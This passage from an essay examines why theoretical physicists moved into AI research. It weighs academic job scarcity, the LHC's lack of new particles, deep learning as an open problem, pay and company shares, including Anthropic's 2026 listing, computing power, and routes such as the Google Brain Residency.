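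Adverts for astronomy jobs rose remarkably through the 1990s, but mostly for postdocs, according to *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (2007). A department with a new telescope grant can hire a postdoc for three years much more easily than it can add a professor. *Legacy of the First Workshop on Gravitational Wave Astrophysics* (2021) reports that in Britain about a fifth of those who finish an astronomy PhD reach a stable academic career, while about half choose to leave academia. It concludes that about a third of those who want a faculty job get one. Its own figures suggest two in five, but either rate would be much higher than in particle theory.

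Condensed-matter theory has no well-known yearly count like Poppitz's. The American Institute of Physics counted about 350 tenured or tenure-track hires a year across all fields in US physics departments in the early 2000s. About 20 of those, or one in seventeen, would have been in high-energy theory. Condensed matter is a much larger field and must have had many more, but some of its jobs go to experimentalists, and there is no good figure for how many theorists compete for the rest. Some physicists believed the prospects were better there. One reader of Woit's blog, who had left academia with a physics PhD, advised unemployed particle theorists to switch to solid-state physics.

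### Does scarcity explain the move to AI?

Jobs were scarce long before AI companies were hiring theorists. Hiring of physicists collapsed in 1971, and the market was bad again in the early 1990s. In *Results of the Survey on the Future of HEP*, from 2001, one respondent called the job market "a joke especially in Europe!" and another worried that by the time a research career failed it would be too late to move to industry. Woit, who was a young theorist in the 1980s, thought in 2020 that the market had barely changed in 30 or 40 years and was, if anything, slightly better than in the 1970s, when particle theorists were making some of their greatest discoveries.

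The scarcity of permanent jobs can explain why some theorists are always looking for other work, but not why so many now choose AI. In 2009, the worst year in the figures Woit reported, his friends in finance told him that their firms were hiring again. A postdoc who didn't get a permanent job that winter would have been more likely to go to a hedge fund than to a machine learning laboratory. A decade later, permanent jobs were about as scarce, but different companies were hiring.

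Many people also leave without looking for an academic job. About two-thirds of physics PhDs make their careers outside universities and national laboratories, as Malik, Karadzhinova-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) note in *Facilitating Non-HEP Career Transition*. Hogan and colleagues found that almost half of the former particle physicists who answered the Snowmass survey had tried to find a job in the field, so the rest apparently hadn't. Some of them may have been deterred by the scarcity of jobs, and others may have preferred different work. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

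Job scarcity is an even weaker explanation for people who already had faculty jobs. Jared Kaplan was a professor before he co-founded Anthropic, and Maissam Barkeshli was one when he joined it, so neither needed to leave physics to find secure work.

Angnis Schmidt-May led a theory group and had, by her own account, more or less secured her career when she left for a start-up working on AI. In a public statement that Woit quotes, she described years of moving between countries and losing touch with friends, and said it had been hard to concentrate on physics while worrying about the next contract. She also felt terrible about encouraging students to follow her. When readers asked why she hadn't stayed to improve things, she replied that she had tried, but that the professors she spoke to defended the system and younger colleagues were afraid to challenge it. She believed she would have stayed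 if the environment had been different, but she decided to leave only when the start-up offered her a job. The shortage of permanent jobs and the offer both played a part, and it isn't clear from her account which mattered more.

Job adverts in particle physics fell by about a quarter in 2020–21, during the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI. If job scarcity drives theorists into AI, more of them should have moved to AI companies in the following year or two than in the years on either side. Someone could check this by tracing the postdocs listed on the Rumor Mill between 2018 and 2023, though ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would make the later years hard to interpret.

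## What made machine learning look like a better research problem?

Theorists looked for other work because permanent jobs were scarce, but many who chose AI also thought it had become the better science. Particle theorists had waited decades for an experiment to contradict their accepted equations, while people training neural networks kept getting results that no theory had predicted.

### What theorists expected from the collider

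The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) smashes protons together in a 27-kilometre ring at CERN. In July 2012 physicists there announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. It was the last particle in the Standard Model to be found. The model is a set of equations from the 1970s that describes the 25 known elementary particles. Few had doubted that the Higgs existed, and many theorists were more interested in what else the collider might find, because they expected it to solve a puzzle called the hierarchy problem.

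The puzzle is why the Higgs boson is so light. Quanta Magazine's *As Supersymmetry Fails Tests, Physicists Seek New Ideas* (2012) explains that other particles should add energy to the Higgs field, which fills all of space, through brief quantum fluctuations. In simplified form,

(Higgs mass)² = starting value + contributions from other particles.

The contributions grow with the square of the highest energy at which the Standard Model still works. If it works up to the Planck scale, the energy at which the quantum effects of gravity become strong, the contributions would be something like 10³² times larger than the left-hand side. The starting value would have to cancel them to about 32 digits. The equations allow such a coincidence, but many theorists found it hard to believe.

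Their favourite solution was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner whose contribution has the opposite sign. If a particle and its partner had the same mass, their contributions would cancel exactly. If the partner is heavier, the remainder grows roughly as M² − m², where M is the partner's mass and m the particle's. Making a very heavy partner ten times heavier therefore makes the remainder about a hundred times larger. In *Where is the New Physics?*, a conference talk from October 2012, Narain said that a solution required a new particle lighter than 1 TeV, or about eight times the mass of the Higgs. A particle that light was within the collider's range.

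No supersymmetric particle has appeared. In November 2012 physicists at a conference in Kyoto presented measurements of several particle decays, all at rates close to the Standard Model's predictions. Mikhail Shifman, who had worked on supersymmetry since 1982, had already urged colleagues to stop inventing contrived versions of the theory. Scientific American's *Supersymmetry and the Crisis in Physics* said that physicists had to prove the theory right within a year or face a complete change of outlook. By September 2016 there was still no sign of the predicted partner particles, although Physics Today's *LHC’s failure to find new particles casts doubt on supersymmetry* (2016) notes that they might be heavier than expected. Ten years later, the journalist Natalie Wolchover reported in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* that the LHC's results match the Standard Model better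 as measurements become more precise.

### Falkowski's prediction

Adam Falkowski, a particle theorist based near Paris, joked on his blog after the Kyoto conference that it was time to apply for jobs in neuroscience. He told Quanta Magazine that if nothing new turned up and nobody built a more powerful collider, he expected particle physicists to "die out naturally" as jobs in the field dwindled each year.

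Bhattacharya's count of hiring across particle physics doesn't show a steady decline. Hiring peaked in 2016, four years after the prediction, and recovered after dropping during the pandemic. But several physicists told Wolchover that the field had continued to shrink as hiring committees and graduate students turned to other subjects.

Falkowski, who predicted the decline of particle physics, now has a more specific view. He told Wolchover that experimental particle physics is dying, and that he has seen talented postdocs change fields or take data science jobs. But he thinks theorists are making good progress on scattering amplitudes, the quantities that give the probability of each possible outcome when particles collide. He works on them himself and hopes machine learning will speed up the research.

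### What deep learning offered

Deep learning, machine learning with networks of many layers, took off in 2012, the year of the Higgs discovery. A network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, later part of Google, trained a network to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

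Nobody had a good theory of why such networks worked so well, and a small example shows the difficulty. Nine squares, each black or white, can make 2⁹ = 512 different pictures. The number of possible rules for sorting those pictures into two groups is 2⁵¹², which has 155 digits. If a researcher gives the network the right answer for 100 of the pictures, 2⁴¹² rules still fit, and most of them do no better than guessing on the other 412. Real photographs allow vastly more rules, yet a trained network usually finds one that also works on pictures it has never seen.

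A researcher with an idea about why this happens could train a small network overnight and try something else the next day. Particle physicists wait much longer for results. CERN wants to build a 91-kilometre collider, but its member countries won't formally approve and fund it before 2028. It would start by colliding electrons and reach its highest energies, about seven times those of the LHC, only towards the end of the century. American physicists would like to build a muon collider instead, which would take roughly 30 years even with federal money.

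Deep learning is an unusual opportunity for a theorist because it has plenty of data and no accepted theory. It has remained an open problem for longer than many people expected. In 2026 Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and 12 co-authors argued in a paper that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning. Kanjun Qiu, who interviewed Simon for the AI company Imbue, called even this claim somewhat controversial in the field.

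### Shunyu Yao

Yao Shunyu, the physicist who left Berkeley for Anthropic, worked in condensed-matter theory as an undergraduate at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Another well-known AI researcher, a computer scientist who went to Tencent, has almost the same name and studied at Tsinghua in the same year. The physicist lists among his results the non-Hermitian skin effect, in which the quantum states of certain systems that exchange energy with their surroundings pile up at the edge. In a May 2026 interview, available in machine-translated English as Sozai's *Yao Shunyu*, he recalled that his undergraduate discovery began when a numerical calculation disagreed with the theory. He concluded that one shouldn't trust pure theory too much.

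Yao then went to Stanford for a doctorate in high-energy theory, partly because he liked very hard problems, and worked on quantum chaos and black holes. Experiments could not reach the energies or distances that theorists were discussing. Theorists could still check whether a new theory was consistent with itself and with established physics at lower energies, which Yao considered a perfectly scientific test. But more than one theory can pass that test, so in his view a researcher's standing depended on the subjective judgement of senior people in the field.

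Yao said that nobody would call his doctoral papers bad, but that they had "practically zero" impact on the world. He began to doubt his choice in the last two years of the PhD, and the doubt became urgent when he received a postdoc offer. He considered quantum computing and AI, which both seemed to offer more opportunities to young people. Once he understood the details, he concluded that AI was closer to his training than quantum computing, where the main difficulty was building the machines. He had seen that some people could assemble a table of lasers and lenses while others still couldn't after six years, and he had no idea why. In AI he could test an idea by training a model.

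He had told Berkeley that he might leave for AI before his postdoc officially began. The physicists there encouraged him to come for as long as he could, so he spent two or three months there, though he officially held the job for only two weeks. He joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024 and worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score. The research went into the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released about four or five months after the work started. He resigned in September 2025, partly over the company's public statements about China, and started at Google DeepMind on 29 September.

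That same month Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, compared AI with the study of heat in the seventeenth century. People didn't know what heat was, but they could still measure how gases behaved. Those measurements led to Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature (PV = k). AI researchers have an equivalent in the scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. A simple version is L = c/Nᵅ, where L is the loss (a measure of error), N is the number of weights, and c and α are constants fitted to measurements. If α were 0.1, a network with ten times as many weights would have a loss about 21 percent lower, but the formula doesn't explain why.

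Yao wrote that the early laws guided the development of heat engines. But practical steam engines were running a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of their efficiency in 1824. That makes the comparison with AI closer, because engineers have also built useful models without waiting for an explanation. In the 2026 interview, Yao compared AI to eighteenth-century physics instead, because physicists then did their own experiments and theory, as AI researchers do now. He thought that moving to AI was a smaller change for a theoretical physicist than moving to experimental physics.

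The comparison has weakened in one respect. Yao said in the same interview that small differences between the leading models on public tests had become mostly noise, and that deciding how a model should behave had become harder. Data can quickly correct a wrong idea about how to lower a loss, but they help less when researchers disagree about what to measure. He also noted in 2025 that people doing core research at the labs no longer publish papers, so outsiders may never see the correction.

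Yao's complaint is not only about the LHC, which was never likely to test his work on black holes. If the collider had found a superpartner in 2015, theorists who build models of new particles would have had much more to do, but Yao probably would not have. If disappointment with the collider were the main cause of departures, model builders should have left for AI at a higher rate than people working on quantum gravity. Nobody has published figures that would show whether they did.

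### Misha Laskin

Laskin is often described as a physicist who moved into AI because of AlphaGo. He grew up in Russia, Israel and a quiet part of Washington state, where he read his parents' copy of Richard Feynman's physics lectures as a teenager. He studied physics and literature at Yale, then earned a PhD at the University of Chicago in many-body quantum physics, which studies how large numbers of quantum particles behave together. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in a podcast interview that he remembered the work fondly and did much of it at a chalkboard.

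Towards the end of his PhD, he felt he had become an expert in a very narrow area. Even if he succeeded, he might wait decades to learn whether his work mattered, though he admitted he was perhaps just impatient. He taught himself to program and founded a start-up that helped shops predict how much stock they would need. It earned money from consulting but never had much of a product, and he didn't enjoy the work.

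AlphaGo caught Laskin's attention while he was running the company. In the second game against Lee, the program's now-famous move 37 looked like a mistake but turned out to be excellent. Laskin said in Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs* that this showed him a machine could be creative as well as strong. He dropped everything to learn deep learning. Around 2018 or 2019 he began working on a list of research problems that OpenAI had published, and emailed its researchers with questions until one introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who took him on as a postdoc. He later joined Google DeepMind, worked on its Gemini models, and co-founded the start-up Reflection AI in 2024.

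钛媒体 places Laskin in graduate school when AlphaGo played Lee, but he says in both of his own interviews that he had already left physics and started the company. By his account, he left because physics took too long to show results, and AlphaGo later drew him to machine learning. Without AlphaGo, he might have stayed in business or started another company.

He also wanted to work on "root node" problems, whose solutions make many other advances possible, and decided that physics had been one a century earlier but no longer was. Jiang Xu, another physics PhD who became interested in deep learning after AlphaGo and later joined OpenAI, similarly told 钛媒体 that he felt he had been born about a century too late, after others had found most of the simple laws. Jared Kaplan has said that he expected AI to progress faster than almost any other science.

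### Theorists who had plenty of experiments

Many condensed-matter theorists have also moved into AI, and Laskin's field was close to theirs. Experimenters in condensed matter can make a new material and measure it within months, and theorists often work in the same building. Something other than a lack of experiments must have attracted these theorists to AI.

Some physicists saw neural networks as another case of emergence, the collective behaviour they already studied in materials, because a network consists of a huge number of simple operations. Maissam Barkeshli was still at the University of Maryland when he joined a research collaboration on how AI systems work. The university's announcement, *UMD Physicist Selected for Prestigious Simons Collaboration to Study Inner Workings*, said that his background in collective phenomena would guide his approach. Yasaman Bahri, a researcher at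 Google DeepMind who also works on condensed matter, describes her aim as building scientific foundations for deep learning through theory and experiment, often with tools from statistical mechanics. These descriptions show what interests them, but not why pursuing it required leaving a physics department.

Dan Roberts, a theorist who went to OpenAI, has similarly argued that deep networks can be understood as whole systems, the way physicists understand a large collection of atoms, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. The interviewers wondered whether physicists were moving because they had special abilities or because other physicists were doing it. The resemblance between the subjects may not be the only attraction, since a theorist who sees several former colleagues join a lab learns that the job exists and that theorists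 can get it.

Ekin Dogus Cubuk gave a more practical reason. He develops algorithms and simulations for studying solids such as glasses and battery materials, and finished a Harvard PhD in applied physics in 2016. According to Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), he had expected to stay in academia but saw professors spending much of their time on grant proposals. His best friend from college told him that he could do more theoretical physics at Google than at a university. Cubuk took a one-year position there and got a permanent job in 2018. He left in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs, partly because solid-state physics needed experiments as well as theory and simulation, and he had found it difficult to build a laboratory inside a software company.

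Cosmologists also have plenty of data. Benjamin Thorne worked on astrophysics before joining Atomic Industries, a start-up that automates the design of industrial tools, work that involves heat transfer and fluid flow. In the summary of a talk about what he calls the difficult process of leaving academia, he recommends this kind of AI to young physicists because it is full of interesting opportunities, and doesn't mention a lack of observations. This is a single case, and Thorne was speaking partly to persuade others to follow him.

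These accounts suggest that researchers from several fields moved because they wanted a problem on which they could make visible progress within a few years. Yao's obstacle was a lack of experiments, Laskin's was the long wait for results, and Cubuk's was grant writing. The wish for faster progress would explain more of these moves than the failure to find new particles does.

Even that doesn't explain why they had to leave physics. Jesse Thaler, a particle theorist, stayed at MIT and helped found an institute for AI and fundamental physics. He told FirstPrinciples that when friends in particle theory began using machine learning, he joked that they were theorists and should be doing "deep thinking". He has since applied machine learning to physics, and physics to machine learning.

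### Is particle physics just hard?

Cari Cesarotti, a postdoc in CERN's theory group, told Wolchover, "Particle physics isn't dead; it's just hard." She had heard people call it dead since before she entered the field. She thinks such talk can make itself true by persuading talented people to move to easier fields, which leaves fewer to find the answer. She was defending the field even though she still had no permanent job.

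She also said that AI makes people worse at physics because chatbots make mistakes and students rely on them too much. The complaint about mistakes quickly became outdated. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 percent of a set of unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a leading researcher about a day, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Her worry about students is harder to dismiss, since a student can get the right answer from a model without learning how to find one.

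Matt Strassler, a particle physicist affiliated with Harvard, has disputed the pessimism from the beginning. When the press called the Kyoto results a blow to supersymmetry, Strassler (2012) replied in *Remember That “Blow” to Supersymmetry (And Other Theories)?* that nobody had "even suffered a scratch". He objected to judging supersymmetry by its most popular versions. In other versions, the new particles are no heavier than the known ones but decay in ways that make them hard to detect.

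Strassler still holds that view. He told Wolchover that light, short-lived particles could have gone unnoticed in data the LHC has already collected, and might show up as a slight excess of muon pairs. He is also excited about experiments on the radioactive decay of thorium-229, which might reveal that the constants of nature vary. These searches are much cheaper and quicker than building a new collider. They have found nothing so far, and he accepts that the century or so in which one discovery led to the next has ended for now.

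Cesarotti and Strassler give good reasons to keep working on particle physics, but those reasons don't offer much to a theorist who wants to know within five years whether an idea is right. Such a theorist could agree with them that the field is alive and still choose AI.

### Reasons given after the move

Yao meant to write down his reasons when he left physics, but he was too busy and did it a year later. Laskin gave his interviews several years after leaving, when he was running a start-up that needed investors and recruits. Both had done well by then, so they could easily remember a gamble as a sound judgement about where science was heading. Someone who moved for the same reasons and failed would be much less likely to be interviewed on a podcast. The two men's accounts also don't cover people with different motives, such as those who went into AI because they worried about its dangers.

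Yao's two accounts agree on the main points, including the lack of experiments and the wish for a field with more room for young people, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he also credits his former colleagues at Anthropic with getting him an interview, and it is unclear whether he would have left Berkeley without them.

Better evidence would come from what theorists wrote before they left, and from comparing those who left with colleagues who had the same complaints but stayed. Falkowski made his joke about neuroscience within days of the Kyoto results, when he had no career change to justify, and thirteen years later he was still a particle physicist in Paris.

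## How much of the move do pay and computing power explain?

When Misha Laskin and Yao Shunyu explained why they left physics, they talked about research, not money. But a move to an AI company often brings a large raise, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has made two former theorists very rich. Pay probably helps to explain why theorists leave universities, but it explains less well why they choose AI over other well-paid work. Access to computing power explains some of that choice, mostly among people who want to study the largest models.

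### What AI researchers earn

The best pay data cover AI researchers, not physicists. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They began with a database of academic papers, which lists authors' names and institutions but not their pay. For each author, they searched government records for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, so they used employment records to look for the one who had worked at the institution within two years of the paper's publication. They found a match for 63 percent of the author–paper pairs. The pay figures come from records that US states keep for unemployment insurance.

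Akcigit and colleagues counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI, or a related subject such as data science, than in any other field. A string theorist with 20 physics papers who joined Anthropic and published three papers on language models would not qualify. The sample is most likely to include theorists who moved early and then published a lot about AI.

| Pay needed to be among the best-paid AI researchers (2015 dollars) | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
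|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | +226% |
| Top 1% in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 | +30% |
| Top 10% in industry | $236,300 | $517,300 | +119% |
| Top 10% in universities | $183,500 | $185,700 | +1% |

Most researchers earned far less. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Industry paid men about 70 percent more and women 47 percent more than universities did, up from 21 and 11 percent in the previous decade.

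The university averages include PhD students and part-time teachers, so they understate what an AI professor earned. For a physicist, the average for university scientists in all fields, about $85,000 in 2021, is probably a better guide. After inflation, that was slightly less than in 2001. Postdocs usually earned less.

### The raise after leaving

People often get a raise when they change jobs, so Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who went into industry had grown by 63 percent relative to the earnings of the others.

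Among scientists in all fields, the equivalent gain from leaving was 23 percent. The gain for AI researchers was nearly three times as large. A theorist who moved into AI probably gained more than the average scientist who left, though there is no separate figure for physicists.

The people who left for industry had typically earned about $57,000 two years before they moved, while those who changed universities had earned about $90,000. This suggests that many of the leavers were postdocs or in other junior jobs. A 63 percent raise would have taken them to about $92,000, plus whatever raise the university group got. That would matter to someone on a postdoc's salary, but the total would still be far below $1.94 million.

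The difference in starting pay also complicates the comparison. A postdoc who becomes a professor gets a substantial raise too, so part of the 63 percent may come from leaving a junior job rather than from leaving a university. Earnings in the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the moves, which makes this explanation less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

Survivorship bias may also inflate this figure. The estimate includes only people who were still working in industry three years after the move, and about 30 percent of those who left universities returned within five years. If those who returned quickly had done badly in industry, the average gain from leaving was smaller than 63 percent.

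Researchers who moved also published 65 percent fewer papers a year than if they had followed the university group's pattern. Their output fell from about two papers a year to about three every four years. Their rate of patenting rose by 530 percent, from about one patent every 17 years to one every two or three. For a theorist, publishing less is a drawback of taking the higher salary, because a physics department deciding whether to hire them back would want to see recent publications.

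### Who left universities, and when

By 2019, 68 percent of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. Younger researchers accounted for most of the increase in departures. Akcigit and colleagues found that 4.4 percent of university AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2010 and 6.6 percent in 2021, when only 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over left. About 20 percent of the younger group would leave within five years at the 2010 rate, and 29 percent at the 2021 rate.

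The people working in industry changed as well. Their median age fell from 39 to 37, while in universities it stayed at 42. Americans' share of industry's AI researchers fell from 51 percent in the 2000s to 45 percent in the 2010s, as the shares born in China and India grew. Women's share rose from 16 to 29 percent in universities but only from 19 to 23 percent in industry. Women earned 83 percent of what men did in universities and about 72 percent in industry.

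After 2017, young researchers left more often for companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old, while the rate at which they left for newer or smaller companies stayed at about 2.6 percent a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were both less than 20 years old, so these figures describe the hiring boom at firms like Microsoft better than the hiring of theorists at Anthropic.

Some researchers earned money from industry without leaving their universities. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. The true share is probably higher, because the records leave out most consulting. Among scientists in all fields, the share with such second jobs hardly changed.

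### Company shares

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares. Typically, a company promises a new employee a set number of shares and hands them over in instalments over several years. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, employees can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a private sale. Joining a young company is therefore partly a bet, since its shares may end up worth nothing or many times the employee's salary.

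Anthropic's early employees won that bet. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It sold the shares at $83 each. At that price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. At least 400 early hires had $100 million or more.

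The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. The seven co-founders own about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. If the $232 billion includes their shares, everyone else has an average of $17.5 million. Setting aside $100 million for each of the 400 early hires leaves an average of less than $11 million for the rest. That is still more than most professors earn in a lifetime, but recent recruits probably have much less, because the company was already worth a lot when they joined.

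Even these fortunes depend on the share price, which moved sharply in the first two weeks. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 on the second. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that they were below $83 as recently as 25 November, then closed at $121.04 on 3 December. An employee with $10 million in shares at the offer price would have had about $14.6 million by then. Most of it would have been on paper, because employees other than the founders could sell only 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results.

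The listing came during a steep fall in AI stocks. Between 6 October and 20 November, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value and the Nasdaq Composite index lost 17.9 percent, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia had problems of its own, including the departure of its chief executive, but investors also doubted that companies could keep spending so much on AI. A theorist considering a job at a start-up that winter had good reason to discount the shares in the offer.

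The figures from Akcigit and colleagues include almost none of this wealth. Their data count shares as pay when an employee receives them but leave out any later rise in value, and the data end in 2021, the year Anthropic began. The top salaries in the table above therefore understate what the most successful people in industry have made since. Anthropic is also exceptional. Theorists who joined start-ups that failed got nothing for their shares, and nobody has published an average that includes those theorists.

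### Computing power

Computing power is a separate reason to move from pay, because a higher salary wouldn't let a theorist buy a frontier lab's computers. The computation needed to train a network is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. Suppose a researcher wants to test a scaling law on networks of a million to a billion weights and increases the data in proportion. The largest network has a thousand times as many weights as the smallest and a thousand times as much data, so training it takes a million times as much computation. A network of ten billion weights would take a hundred times as much computation as the one with a billion.

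A university group can measure the lower end of the curve on a small budget. To test whether the formula still holds at the upper end, it needs a very large budget or a partner that is already training models of that size. Jared Kaplan did his best-known work on scaling laws with researchers at OpenAI while he was still a professor, so a theorist could sometimes use a lab's computers without giving up a university post.

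Universities fell behind companies in computing power early. Akcigit and colleagues note that Google set up its Brain research group in 2011 and trained networks on about 16,000 processors. They argue that the advantage has since shifted to companies because few universities can afford the data, chips and computing centres. This argument is an interpretation, since their data record people's jobs and pay but not how much computing power anyone had.

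Access to the models matters too. Companies generally keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Outsiders can question such a model and study its answers, but interpretability researchers need to see the numbers inside the network as it runs. They can do this at a university with a model whose weights are public, but to study a company's newest model they usually have to work for the company or get special permission.

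Plenty of research needs neither high pay nor great computing power. Universities still produced 68 percent of AI papers at the end of the 2010s, down from 73 percent around 2000, even though most AI researchers had moved to industry by then. A theorist studying why neural networks learn at all can often use one small enough to train overnight. Ekin Dogus Cubuk left Google, which has some of the largest computing centres in the world, partly because he needed a physical laboratory.

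Computing power therefore explains the move well for theorists who train large models or measure how they scale, but poorly for those who work on the mathematics of small networks. Its effect is hard to separate from that of pay, because the companies with the most computing power also tend to pay the most.

### Did theorists move for the money?

More AI researchers left universities in the 2010s, as pay at the top of industry rose quickly and the gap with university pay widened. This is consistent with pay being the main reason they left. But image recognition improved dramatically in 2012, which made AI researchers more valuable to companies and also made the subject more interesting. Both the money and the science could have drawn people away, and the timing can't show which mattered more.

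Individual theorists provide a slightly better test. Kaplan began spending part of his time on machine learning in early 2018. According to 钛媒体, he had worked on collider physics, cosmology and string theory, and had become frustrated that they were progressing more slowly than he had hoped. Friends told him that AI was becoming important. Sam McCandlish joined OpenAI the same year, when it was still a non-profit and had no shares to give him. Top salaries in AI were already high, so money could have played some part, but neither man could have expected a fortune from Anthropic, which didn't exist until 2021.

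Like the other co-founders, Kaplan and McCandlish have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in Anthropic. The pledge is weak evidence of why they entered AI, because it became public in January 2026, when they were already rich. At the offer price, each one's remaining 20 percent would still be worth about $4 billion.

Yao moved in 2024, when AI companies were already paying very well, so money could explain the timing. It is a weaker explanation for his departure from Anthropic. Many start-ups give employees no shares until they have stayed a full year, and Yao started at Google DeepMind two days before his first anniversary at Anthropic. If Anthropic had such a rule, he may have given up shares that later became extremely valuable, though Google could have compensated him.

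People's stated motives are weak evidence either way. According to Fore, Anthropic has tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, which gives applicants a reason to talk about the work. Other statements are ambiguous. Jiang Xu, the physics PhD who later joined OpenAI, told 钛媒体 that he thought everyone should ride a rocket once in their life. He may have meant wealth, excitement or both.

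Whether people who chose safety work are exceptions to the money explanation depends on where they work and what other offers they had. Someone who studies safety at Anthropic gets the same kind of shares as a colleague who trains models. A non-profit such as METR has no shares to offer, so a theorist who turns down a frontier lab to work there gives up the chance of becoming very rich. A theorist who joined METR without an offer from a lab gave up no such chance, and might even have earned more than in a postdoc.

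Finance makes the money explanation less convincing. Theorists could leave physics for well-paid jobs on Wall Street in the 1990s, long before AI companies were hiring them, and banks and hedge funds still hire people with the same mathematical skills. A theorist who wanted only a higher income could have left at almost any time in the past 30 years. AI companies may have offered the most recent leavers more than hedge funds did, but that can't explain someone like McCandlish, who went to a non-profit when finance was an obvious alternative.

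Michael Douglas went the other way, from finance back to university research. He presumably took a large pay cut, but he could probably afford it after eight years at one of the world's most profitable hedge funds.

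## Who moved between 2014 and 2020, and by what routes?

Between 2014 and 2020, theorists reached AI companies mainly by three routes. Some spent a year as paid trainees at Google, some went straight into research jobs, and some worked for a company part-time while keeping a university post. Several already had a friend in the field. Most of the evidence comes from their own websites and interviews, or from their employers' and funders' web pages, so survivorship bias is a problem here too.

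### Looking for a way out in 2016

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked Jared Kaplan, an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, how to persuade physicists to work on AI. Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversation, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, May 24, 2016* (2016), are useful because Kaplan was still in physics and had no move of his own to justify.

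Kaplan said that physicists seldom received unsolicited job offers from other fields and had no standard place to look for such jobs. He thought they usually found work through their peers. Young physicists also had reasons to keep quiet about thinking of leaving. Those who did leave typically wanted a better salary than a postdoc's, more practical work, or a clearer benefit to the world. He added that some AI labs, such as Google's, could compete on salary.

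Kaplan expected a company that wanted physicists to hire a few graduate students or recent postdocs and then find others through them. He thought established physicists might come to a conference about AI but were unlikely to change careers.

The movement of physicists into technology companies had drawn press attention by January 2017, when Wired published "Move Over, Coders — Physicists Will Soon Rule Silicon Valley". Its main subject was Oscar Boykin, who had a physics PhD from UCLA and worked at the payments company Stripe with three other physicists. Boykin thought that neural networks were mostly linear algebra and probability, which physicists already knew, and that physicists could learn to train one fairly easily. He recalled that his physicist friends had been going into finance ten years earlier. Kaplan had also told Karnofsky that finance firms were recruiting physicists about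 ten years before.

The article is better evidence about software jobs than about AI research. Most of the physicists in it were predicting fraud, choosing advertisements or building systems to handle large amounts of data. One, Yonatan Zunger, had a Stanford PhD in string theory and had helped build Google's early computing systems. Others were astrophysicists, or had only a bachelor's or master's degree in physics.

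The ex-physicist John McGowan replied on Math Blog that none of this was new, since most physicists who leave the field end up in some kind of software development. He also warned that so many of them knew statistics and programming that competition for data science jobs would remain fierce. He was probably right about software, but by then Google had begun training people from other fields as machine learning researchers, and a few of them were theorists.

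### The Google Brain Residency

In October 2015 Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, launched a 12-month training role for people who wanted to become machine learning researchers. The first residents arrived in June 2016 (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*). Some had just finished a bachelor's degree and others had a PhD, in subjects that included physics, mathematics and neuroscience.

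The Google Brain residency had 27 people in its first class (Google, 2018) and 35 in its second (Metz and Liu, 2017, *The Google Brain Residency Program*). Neither announcement gives the number of physicists. Even if a quarter of these 62 residents had been theoretical physicists, the programme would have brought only about 15 into AI in its first two years.

Google had renamed the programme the AI Residency by the time of the 2018 class. According to a page for applicants to that class, residents spent the first two weeks of the year on orientation and introductory classes in deep learning. Each then did a one-week project while looking for longer projects and for mentors among the company's researchers. They could choose from a list of projects or propose their own, and could have several mentors at once. Google expected them to read the literature, do research and publish it.

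Colin Raffel, who joined the residency's first class just after finishing a PhD, compares it in *My Year at Brain* to a year of a PhD spent at Google instead of a university. He thought it might be like the first year without the classes for somebody new to machine learning, and more like one of the later years for an experienced researcher. A theorist would have been somewhere in between, with years of research experience but little knowledge of machine learning.

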